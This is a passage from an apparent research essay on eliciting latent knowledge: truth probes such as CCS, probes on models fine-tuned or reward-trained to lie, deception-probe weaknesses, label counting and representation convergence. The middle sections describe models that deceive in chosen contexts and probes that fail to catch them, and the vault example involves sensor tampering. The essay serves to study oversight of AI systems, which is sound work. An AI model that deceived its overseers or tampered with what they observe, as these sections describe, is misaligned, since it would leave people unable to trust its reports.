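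- **Nearly unambiguous text.** The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- **Similar tokens.** Replacing one of the tokens used in the proof with another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not one also knows the text.

Liu and colleagues intend the last assumption only for combinations of concepts that are relevant to the given text. It can't hold for every combination, because then the relative probabilities of these tokens would hardly depend on the concepts, and the embedding would barely change from one text to the next.

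They tested one consequence on the same 27 concepts that Park and colleagues used. For each concept, they computed the difference between paired representations and trained a linear classifier. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier lined up with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. This fits the theory but is a weak test, because a classifier trained to separate pairs should line up with the difference between them, and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

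For eliciting latent knowledge, the weights in step 4 matter most. A concept that is unrelated to the next token drops out of the sum, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it in the embedding. In text written by people, the concept behind a sentence about the vault may well be what the writer believed about the diamond, and a linear probe for that concept would be a human simulator.

The theory also covers only the final layer, as does the work of Park and colleagues. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

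### Looking for truth without labels

If a language model represents truth as a direction in its activations, it might be possible to find that direction without asking people what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). They wrote out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and ran a language model on both versions. They subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" versions, to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No". They then trained a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true.

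Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities toward a sum of 1, because exactly one version is true. The second pushes the smaller probability toward 0, so that the probe favors one version. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

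Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. This clearly reduced the accuracy of direct answers in only one model, UnifiedQA, where it fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was evidently picking up something other than what the model was about to output.

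### Anything can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss has no special connection with truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe answers "yes" by outputting 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version. If it is odd, the probe does the reverse. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0.

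A second theorem shows that any probe can be modified to give any desired list of answers without changing a symmetric version of the loss. The modification replaces both of the probe's outputs with one minus their value wherever the probe disagrees with the list.

These constructions use unrestricted readers, so a linear probe might still have found truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews in prompts that ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and the outputs of two other unsupervised methods also tracked the random word.

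To do this, a probe has to give opposite outputs for the "positive" and "negative" versions of one review and swap them when the final word changes. Its output is then an xor of the label and the word, so the model must have stored something like that xor along a direction. Requiring a probe to be linear evidently restricts it less than it seems to.

The other distractions were more realistic. When the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice's opinion was stated much more emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described only her general attitude. The talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* presents her as an anti-capitalist who always gives wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else.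 Almost half of the CCS probes learned to give her answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

A person's beliefs are about as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. The human watching the vault's camera is one such character.

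### Models that are wrong only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models that give false answers. They fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. A good probe should recover the right answer even when the prompt contains "Bob".

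They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always gets the order backwards. Their best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the two contexts scored 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the probe would score about 0.81. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. Probes worked best in the middle layers. A separate method that looks for unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

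These results are encouraging for cases where people know the answers to the easy questions and the model has learned a simple rule for when to be wrong. The researchers also knew the right answers to the hard questions, so the experiments can't show whether a probe would still follow the truth on a question that every human gets wrong.

### Truth and deception probes in 2026

Recent work uses larger models and mostly tests how far a probe generalises beyond its training statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B reach an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. They also transfer well among five types of truth, but to only some tests of honesty. Training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked well on each of them. So that model has a general direction for truth, but a narrow training set is often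 not enough to find it.

The same work finds that probes transfer less well after the model's chat training than before it between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear). It also finds that the two probe directions move further apart. The drop in transfer is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on an inner product.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements without the word "not". From the fourth layer on, they were almost flawless on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early-layer probes may have detected whether the things named in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "Germany" don't,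 so the probes would classify "Paris is not in Germany" as false.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds the same reversal in models that lie. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1, and in some contexts the model has to report it falsely. In honest contexts, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those contexts can't distinguish the two. In deceptive contexts the two are opposites, and these probes had an AUROC near 0 at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model that reward training had taught to lie in every deceptive trial tested.

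This is the same problem as with D and S in the vault, but in a real language model, where both the truth and the prescribed answer were linearly readable. The work's claim covers only what a probe can decode, not what the model believes or uses. Results were better with the quirky models, perhaps partly because the successful probes read the middle layers, where the answer the model is about to give may be less prominent.

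Probes trained to detect deception directly have a similar weakness in their labels. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a common method in which the model processes true statements after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Since all the statements are true, the label depends only on which instruction the model received. A probe could therefore learn to recognise an instruction to lie rather than a lie that nobody asked for.

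Methods that need few or no labels still tend to find whatever is most prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS, other unsupervised methods, and probes trained on easy number comparisons and applied to harder tasks. The researchers gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem, and marked one of the two at random with extra punctuation, a different tense or a note that some character agreed with it. All three kinds of marking could lower accuracy, and the more salient ones lowered it most.

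Most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the methods were often at least as confident about political opinions as about maths, and one classified every liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes, or adding a few easy labels to an unsupervised method, helped only in some cases.

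The same researchers warn in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that such failures could go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, and without those answers nobody could tell a probe that had found political leaning or a character's opinion from one that had found the truth.

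## Can a few human labels settle which concept is meant?

A few human labels can settle which concept is meant if something else has already narrowed the possible readings to a short list, and if those readings disagree on some of the labelled cases. Some labels are usually necessary, because a concept that matters to people may not stand out in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a deliberately extreme example, in which the "better" poem in each pair was the one containing the word "sun". A method that labels examples without human help did no better than guessing, since such a personal preference cannot be inferred from the poems.

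### Counting the labels

Suppose a network stores 20 yes-or-no factors, each in its own variable, and one of them is the concept we want. Four labels allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of yes and no, which is too few to distinguish 20 candidates. Five labels allow 32, which is enough if we choose five scenes across which no two factors have the same pattern.

If we don't know whether a 1 in a given variable means "yes" or "no", the list doubles to 40 candidates and the minimum rises to six labels. We need more labels if we choose the scenes at random. If the factors behave like independent coin tosses, each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 12 labels there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong candidate remains.

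The number grows quickly if the concept may combine several variables:

| What the concept may be | Candidates | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 variables | 20 | 5 |
| One of the variables or its opposite | 40 | 6 |
| Any function of at most two variables | 1,942 | 11 |
| Any function of all 20 variables | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the last row, the 20 variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values, and the answer for one combination can't be inferred from the answers for the others. Even if all but one of the combinations are labelled, two functions still fit the labels.

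The encoding determines which row applies. If the network scrambled the same 20 factors, "the diamond is there" could be a complicated function of all the variables. Practical learning methods need far fewer than a million labels because they favour simple functions, but that preference helps only if the concept is simple in the network's encoding, which is also an assumption.

### How an auxiliary variable identifies the factors

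To justify the short list, we need a reason to think that each variable holds one factor. An *auxiliary variable* can provide that reason. This is an extra observed fact about each example, such as the time of day, and it doesn't have to answer any question we care about. Independence alone isn't enough, as the rotated pair of diamond position and lamp brightness showed.

Suppose the diamond's position and the lamp's brightness both have a variance of 1 by day, but the position's variance rises to 4 at night. By day the pairs form a round cloud, so the rotated variables a and b are independent. At night the cloud is stretched in one direction, and a and b have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If we require the factors to be independent both by day and at night, we can reject a and b.

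Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general theorem of this kind for a model they call the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). The model has three parts:

1. The n latent variables are independent of each other once we know the auxiliary variable u.
2. Each latent variable has a density proportional to Q(z) exp(T₁(z)λ₁(u) + … + Tₖ(z)λₖ(u)). The functions T are its *statistics*, and the weights λ depend on u. A normal distribution whose mean and variance both change with u has k = 2, with the statistics z and z².
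3. A decoder turns the latent variables into an observation, possibly with added noise, and never sends two different settings of them to the same place.

Now suppose that two such models give the same distribution of observations for every value of u. The proof first removes the noise and takes the logarithm of both densities. Each side then has a part that depends only on the observation, a part that depends only on u, and the sum of the products T(z)λ(u). Subtracting the equation for a reference value u₀ cancels the first part. For any other value u₁, this leaves

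T(z)·(λ(u₁) − λ(u₀)) = T′(z′)·(λ′(u₁) − λ′(u₀)) + constant

where T(z) is the list of all nk statistics and the primes mark the second model. Each further value of u therefore supplies one linear measurement of the statistics, much as each token supplied one measurement of the embedding in Roeder's theorem. Solving for nk statistics takes nk measurements, so with the reference value we need nk + 1 distinct values of u. Ten latent variables with two statistics each need 21.

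These values must also shift the distributions in enough different ways, meaning the nk differences in λ must be linearly independent. If nightfall always stretched both factors equally, the cloud would stay round and no number of values would rule out the rotation. Weights drawn independently at random almost surely meet this condition.

The theorem assumes that we know the full distribution of observations at each of the 21 values, which would take unlimited data, so 21 labelled examples would not be enough. In one simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues used 40 values with 1,000 examples each to recover just five latent variables. The recovered variables had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while three other autoencoders failed to recover them.

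So far, the statistics are known up to an invertible linear map and a constant. If each latent variable has at least two statistics and the functions are smooth enough, the linear map reduces to a reordering, and each recovered variable is an invertible function of one true variable. With only one statistic, the same result holds if that statistic both rises and falls, as z² does. The result fails for normal variables when only their means change, because shifting a rotationally symmetric distribution doesn't change its shape, so rotated versions of the variables fit the data equally well.

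So we get separate variables, but in unknown order, in arbitrary units and without names. The independence condition is also hard to meet. At any given time of day, what the vault's screen shows depends on whether the diamond is there, so those two facts could not both be latent variables in this model. The theorem also assumes continuous latent variables, so it does not cover the 20 yes-or-no factors. The researchers originally claimed that it also covered discrete observations, such as text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

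### Recovering only the concepts we want

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, reduce the requirement by recovering only chosen concepts. They treat a concept as a direction in some latent space, and its value as the position along that direction. Data about a concept comes from filtering a large collection of examples, for instance by keeping only images of dark red objects. The theory models errors in the filtering as Gaussian noise.

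Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, or *environments*, one unfiltered and n + 1 filtered. Five concepts would take seven environments, compared with 2n + 1 = 11 for an iVAE-style proof. Methods that recover the whole latent space usually need about as many environments as the space has dimensions, which could be 1,000. The theorem recovers each concept's value up to order, scale and a constant shift. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered on the first but not the second, but the method doesn't require information about which concepts each dataset was filtered on. In small synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones.

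*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares classes of examples without assuming that concepts are directions. If sharks involve the concepts "predator" and "sleek body" and turtles involve "shell", comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "shell" but not from each other. Recovering every concept that depends on the class requires, for each such concept, a set of classes that together involve all the others but not that one. The concepts are then recovered up to their order and an invertible change to each one.

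The approach leaves concepts that don't vary with the class, such as lighting, mixed together in one block unless further conditions hold. It still offers some guarantees when the classes are diverse enough to separate only some of the concepts. But the theory assumes that concepts are independent once the class is known, and that the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one.

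### How far a hundred labels go

People can also label the factors directly. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four image datasets, with the true factor values available for only 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images were 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data doesn't apply here, because the labels give some of the factors' values.

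Even 100 labelled images were enough to pick out well-disentangled models among those trained without labels. Also using the labels during training gave better results in 70.5% of comparisons. A network trained on the labels alone did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled images, which suggests much of the structure came from the unlabelled data and the design of the models. The methods also tolerated crude labels, including ones rounded to at most five values and ones in which each value had a 10% chance of being random. The images were simple and had known factors, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other data.

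If an encoder has already separated the factors, the labels only have to match its variables to human concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows with log(d/δ), where d is the number of variables and δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 1% and everything else fixed, going from 10 variables to 10,000 slightly less than doubles their bound in the simplest case. The proof assumes that each concept corresponds to exactly one variable and that the variables are not too strongly correlated.

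Their experiments show that the linear method's accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. The table gives the share of ten concepts that the method matched to the wrong variable with each encoder, on the same synthetic data. The first encoder comes from the dataset's creators, and the second is an iVAE.

| Encoder | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
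| iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |

Using 20 examples with the first encoder worked better than using 1,000 with the second, probably because the first had separated the factors much more cleanly. Its variables also predicted the true factors far more accurately after matching, which supports this explanation.

### When labels track "looks safe"

All of these methods recover whatever the labels or groups track. If people build a dataset of scenes in which "the diamond is safe" by watching the video, they select scenes that look safe. Rajendran and colleagues' theorem would then recover "the diamond looks safe", which differs from "the diamond is safe" in the tampered scenes that Christiano and colleagues worry about.

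Random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones. Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer in a random 10% of scenes, and a rival concept differs from the right one in 5% of scenes. The right concept then matches 90% of the labels and the rival matches 86%, so enough labels will favour the right one. Now suppose the labeller always goes by the video, which is misleading in 1% of scenes. "Looks safe" matches every label, while "is safe" matches only 99%. The difference is about one label in 100 and about 100 labels in 10,000, so more labels strengthen the evidence for the wrong concept.

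*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that existing methods often treat labelling errors as random or adversarial, although these errors partly reflect how people make judgements. Its statistical framework, which draws on survey research, separates errors caused by ambiguous items from those caused by an annotator's systematic tendencies or by changes within one person. Consistency checks won't necessarily reveal systematic errors. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five people labelled examples for a task at which pretrained models far outperform humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set.

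Labels help when they come from scenes where "is safe" and "looks safe" have different answers. Suppose we start with even odds on which of the two the labels track, and in either case a label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Labels from scenes where the two agree leave the odds unchanged, however many we collect. For a theft that the video doesn't show, the label "no" has a probability of 0.9 if labels track "is safe" and 0.1 if they track "looks safe", so it multiplies the odds in favour of "is safe" by 9. Three such labels bring the odds to 729 to 1, if the errors are independent.

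People need to know what happened in a scene to label it, for instance because they staged a theft or opened the vault afterwards. The labels rule out only the readings that conflict with them in the scenes people checked. For example, they wouldn't rule out the reading "an inspector who opened the vault would see a diamond" until someone staged a theft with a fake good enough to fool the inspector and labelled that scene correctly.

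Ordinary data may contain very few informative cases. Canavan and colleagues point out that most of the examples available for learning to detect malicious code will probably be harmless. They therefore tested methods that learn without labels on training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. The existing methods they tried did significantly worse on such datasets than on standard ones.

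### Can a translator extend its own labels?

If people can label only easy cases, one might hope that an automatic method could extend the labels step by step. Some researchers suspect that no such method can be safe, and they argue for this by supposing that one exists. It takes a predictor and human answers to a question in a limited set of easy cases, and it produces a reporter with two guarantees:

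- **Safety.** The reporter never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- **Generalisation.** It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every new "yes" is certain to be right, so we can add these cases to the labelled set. We can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method again. If we can always find a predictor whose internal state allows a further step, the process continues until it has covered every case. A finite set of easy labels would then determine how the concept applies in situations that nobody had imagined.

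The argument's supporters find this implausible. In their example, a robot operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, and neither does moving or turning a dog. To exclude the mirrored dog from "healthy", the method would need information about what people value in a dog, but the easy labels contained only answers to factual questions. It would need the same information to determine when to stop extending the concept. The supporters conclude that such a method is probably impossible, but admit that they have no formal proof.

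Critics reply that repetition can't create information, so the last reporter's answers can't contain anything that the first labels and the method's assumptions didn't already imply. The supporters agree, and use the repetition only to show how much would follow from the two guarantees.

Another reply is that the process might continue forever while making little progress. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and each new reporter learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. Every round would then add new cases but no new kinds of essay.

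Small errors could also build up, since no real reporter is perfectly safe. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of adding at least one over a hundred rounds would be about 63%. Requiring several reporters to agree would reduce errors only if they made different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same labels.

A more serious objection is that we have little reason to believe a suitable predictor will always exist if "every case" includes those in which the concept itself becomes unclear. The narrow version of ELK excludes these cases, which makes it less surprising that the process could cover the rest. A reporter could answer "unclear" in the excluded cases, and a planner could avoid plans that lead to them.

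One commenter suggested a simpler argument for the same conclusion. If two concepts fit all the easy labels but give different answers in a new case, a reporter that has to be safe under both must answer "no" there. A supporter of the original argument worried that the simpler one would also prove ordinary statistical learning impossible. It doesn't seem to prove this, because ordinary learning does not guarantee that every "yes" will be right.

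The vault example suggests that a method could be safe and still generalise somewhat. A reporter could be designed to answer "yes" only when all four rules that fit the easy labels give that answer, which happens when the diamond is there and the screen shows it. If the right concept is one of the four, this reporter is safe. It also generalises, because it correctly answers "yes" in some scenes too complicated for a person to follow. But it wrongly answers "no" when the diamond is there and the screen doesn't show it.

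Adding its new "yes" cases to the labels would change nothing, because all four rules already gave "yes" for them. The process would stop there unless a new predictor ruled out one of the rules. Its safety depends entirely on the right concept being on the list. If every candidate for "healthy" were based only on the condition of the dog's organs, the mirrored dog would count as healthy under all of them.

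## Do separately trained models arrive at the same representations?

Separately trained models arrive at partly similar representations. Inputs that are close together in one model's representations tend to be close together in another's, but the distances between inputs match less well. How well the representations match depends on the measure, the layer and the kind of data. If they matched closely enough, a tool for reading representations that people had checked on one model could be used on the next.

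### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a red cube and the words "a red cube" are like two shadows of the same object. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on enough photographs and one trained on enough text should come to represent the cube in similar ways. The paper acknowledges that different sensors may capture different information, which would limit this convergence; touch, for example, conveys a cube's shape but not its colour.

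"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and training data. The models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks represented images more alike. The paper then compared how vision models represented Wikipedia images with how language models represented the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched those between a vision model's representations of the images.

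### Two ways to measure similarity

Two models may have different widths, and their axes have no shared meaning, so researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how each model's representations of those inputs relate to one another.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is the simpler measure. For each input, we list the k other inputs closest to it in each model (usually k = 10) and count how many appear on both lists. If three of the ten do, the score for that input is 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

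*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also uses the sizes of the similarities. We subtract each model's average activation, then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives one table of numbers K for the first model and another, L, for the second. CKA measures how closely the tables match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's.

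The neighbour score and CKA can give different results. Suppose one model places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.85.

Neither measure reliably shows whether a linear probe could read the same concept from both models. Stretching one axis of a representation can lower both scores, even though a probe can easily be adjusted for it. CKA can also be high when one model lacks a concept. Suppose two models share one variable with a variance of 100, and each has a second variable, with a variance of 1, that is unrelated to anything in the other model. With plenty of data, their CKA is about 0.9999. If the first model's second variable records tampering, the second model lacks that information despite the high score.

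### The dispute over scale

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. Wider models get higher CKA scores by chance when the number of inputs is limited. Researchers also usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to compare, which gives them more chances at a high score.

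To correct for both effects, they shuffle one model's inputs so that images no longer match their captions, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a threshold c that chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 gives a calibrated score of 0.20. A larger model with a raw score of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.60 would get only 0.125, despite its higher raw score.

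They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

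Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration can remove a real trend. The CKA of unrelated activations depends on their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which they vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 200 in both models, unrelated activations have a CKA of about 0.2. When the calibration takes a maximum over layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, even if the best real match is between other layers. A layer that did not contribute to a model's original score can therefore lower its calibrated score.

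They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models, where 1 means that CKA always rises with size:

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

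This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it, partly because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three sizes each. On LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which the researchers had predicted would not happen. With a simpler normalization of the activations, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA and nearest neighbours.

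### Shared neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them, so the measures differed both in scale and in whether they used distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. Its global measure that ignores distances is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. The measure counts the links that two models' trees share, and a stricter version gives a shared link less weight if its length differs between the models.

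After calibration, shared neighbours and shared tree links both generally increased with model capability. Requiring the distances to match weakened both trends. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, including global ones, but much less on distances. Some of the weakening is to be expected, because the stricter settings heavily discount small mismatches. At the middle setting, a link whose length differs by 10% counts less than a ten-thousandth as much as one whose length matches.

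The evidence for global relations is also weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. The remaining links still matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the researchers couldn't establish that these matches increased with model size.

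Shared neighbours may also reflect only broad categories. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be the only other car among 1,024 images, but among millions it can be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items while keeping the number of neighbours, k, at 10. The agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues point out that some drop is unsurprising, because looking for ten neighbours among millions is a much finer test. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so models with the same kind of input agree on fine detail.

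More detailed captions improved agreement between the vision and language models up to about 100 to 250 words per image. Agreement then levelled off, well below the agreement between two vision models. A reader that has to distinguish a diamond from a good fake needs more than agreement on the category "gemstones".

### Untrained models can look even more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while untrained models with random weights had 0.864. The untrained models' high score could partly reflect the chance effects that Gröger and colleagues describe, since Usama and Chang used raw CKA. But untrained models also scored higher on mutual nearest neighbours, which has a very low chance level here, with 0.592 compared to 0.435 for trained models.

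Random networks still process the same words through similar architectures, much like the untrained vision networks mentioned earlier. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports an average sharing score of 0.223 for those vision networks and 0.196 for trained ones. But the trained networks shared a different structure, so their lower score doesn't show that they learned nothing in common. Training may replace a crude similarity with a more useful one that scores lower.

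Usama and Chang also found that trained models agreed much more in early layers (0.875) than in late ones (0.274). They set the boundary at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Agreement was slightly higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830), though mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. The agreement seems to come more from processing the question than from computing the answer.

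### Why training might choose the same solution

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many tasks. A larger model can represent more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. Shared training data and similar architectures also make convergence more likely.

When several solutions are equally good, the training process determines which one the model reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines *implicit regularization* as the preference that comes from the training algorithm, the starting weights and the way the model is parameterized, without any explicit penalty. Suppose a model has two weights and fits the data whenever they add up to 2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step. It reaches (1, 1), the solution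 with the smallest weights, if it starts from (0, 0), but it reaches (1.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, 0).

This preference can also affect which variables a network uses. Let r(t) be t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what a common type of neuron computes. A network can output x₁ in at least two ways:

- x₁ = r(x₁) − r(−x₁)
- x₁ = ½ [r(x₁ + x₂) − r(−x₁ − x₂) + r(x₁ − x₂) − r(−x₁ + x₂)]

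In the second version, every neuron mixes x₁ with the irrelevant x₂, but the output is the same. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that learn a linear function from Gaussian inputs. With four or more neurons, infinitely many mixed solutions fit perfectly. They prove that if the starting weights are small enough, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, aligns every neuron closely with the target direction, as in the first version. How much each neuron contributes to the output still depends on the starting weights. A network that started exactly at a mixed solution would stay there.

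Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data using only matrices. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size passed their tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs with unlimited data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. This agreement is repeatable but arbitrary, because the penalty selects one geometry from many that reconstruct the data equally well. With enough examples, the data determined which subspace the networks kept, regardless of training method. The method still determined the distances between points within that subspace.

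The effect of weight decay may be smaller in practical networks. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs passed the test for shared neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to their prediction.

### The same output from different internals

Networks with the same output can have different internal representations, and training doesn't always produce the tidier one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same symmetrical skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. In the network found by evolutionary search, the symmetry is visible in the internal representations, and changing a weight usually alters both sides together. The network trained with SGD represents the two sides along separate pathways. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled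 representation*, because it represents one principle several times and mixes things that should be separate.

They suggest that large language models could have the same problem, but they describe this mainly as a theoretical possibility, and one picture is a very small task. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) supports the more general point by fully analyzing the best solutions for deep linear networks. Solutions that compute the same function can differ in how easy their representations are to interpret.

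In the vault example, a fractured predictor might represent the diamond's presence separately for daylight and night scenes. A reader trained on daylight scenes could then fail at night, even though the predictor's forecasts were perfect in both. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such fractures are largely invisible in ordinary data but can become visible when someone intervenes.

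### Which agreement comes from the world?

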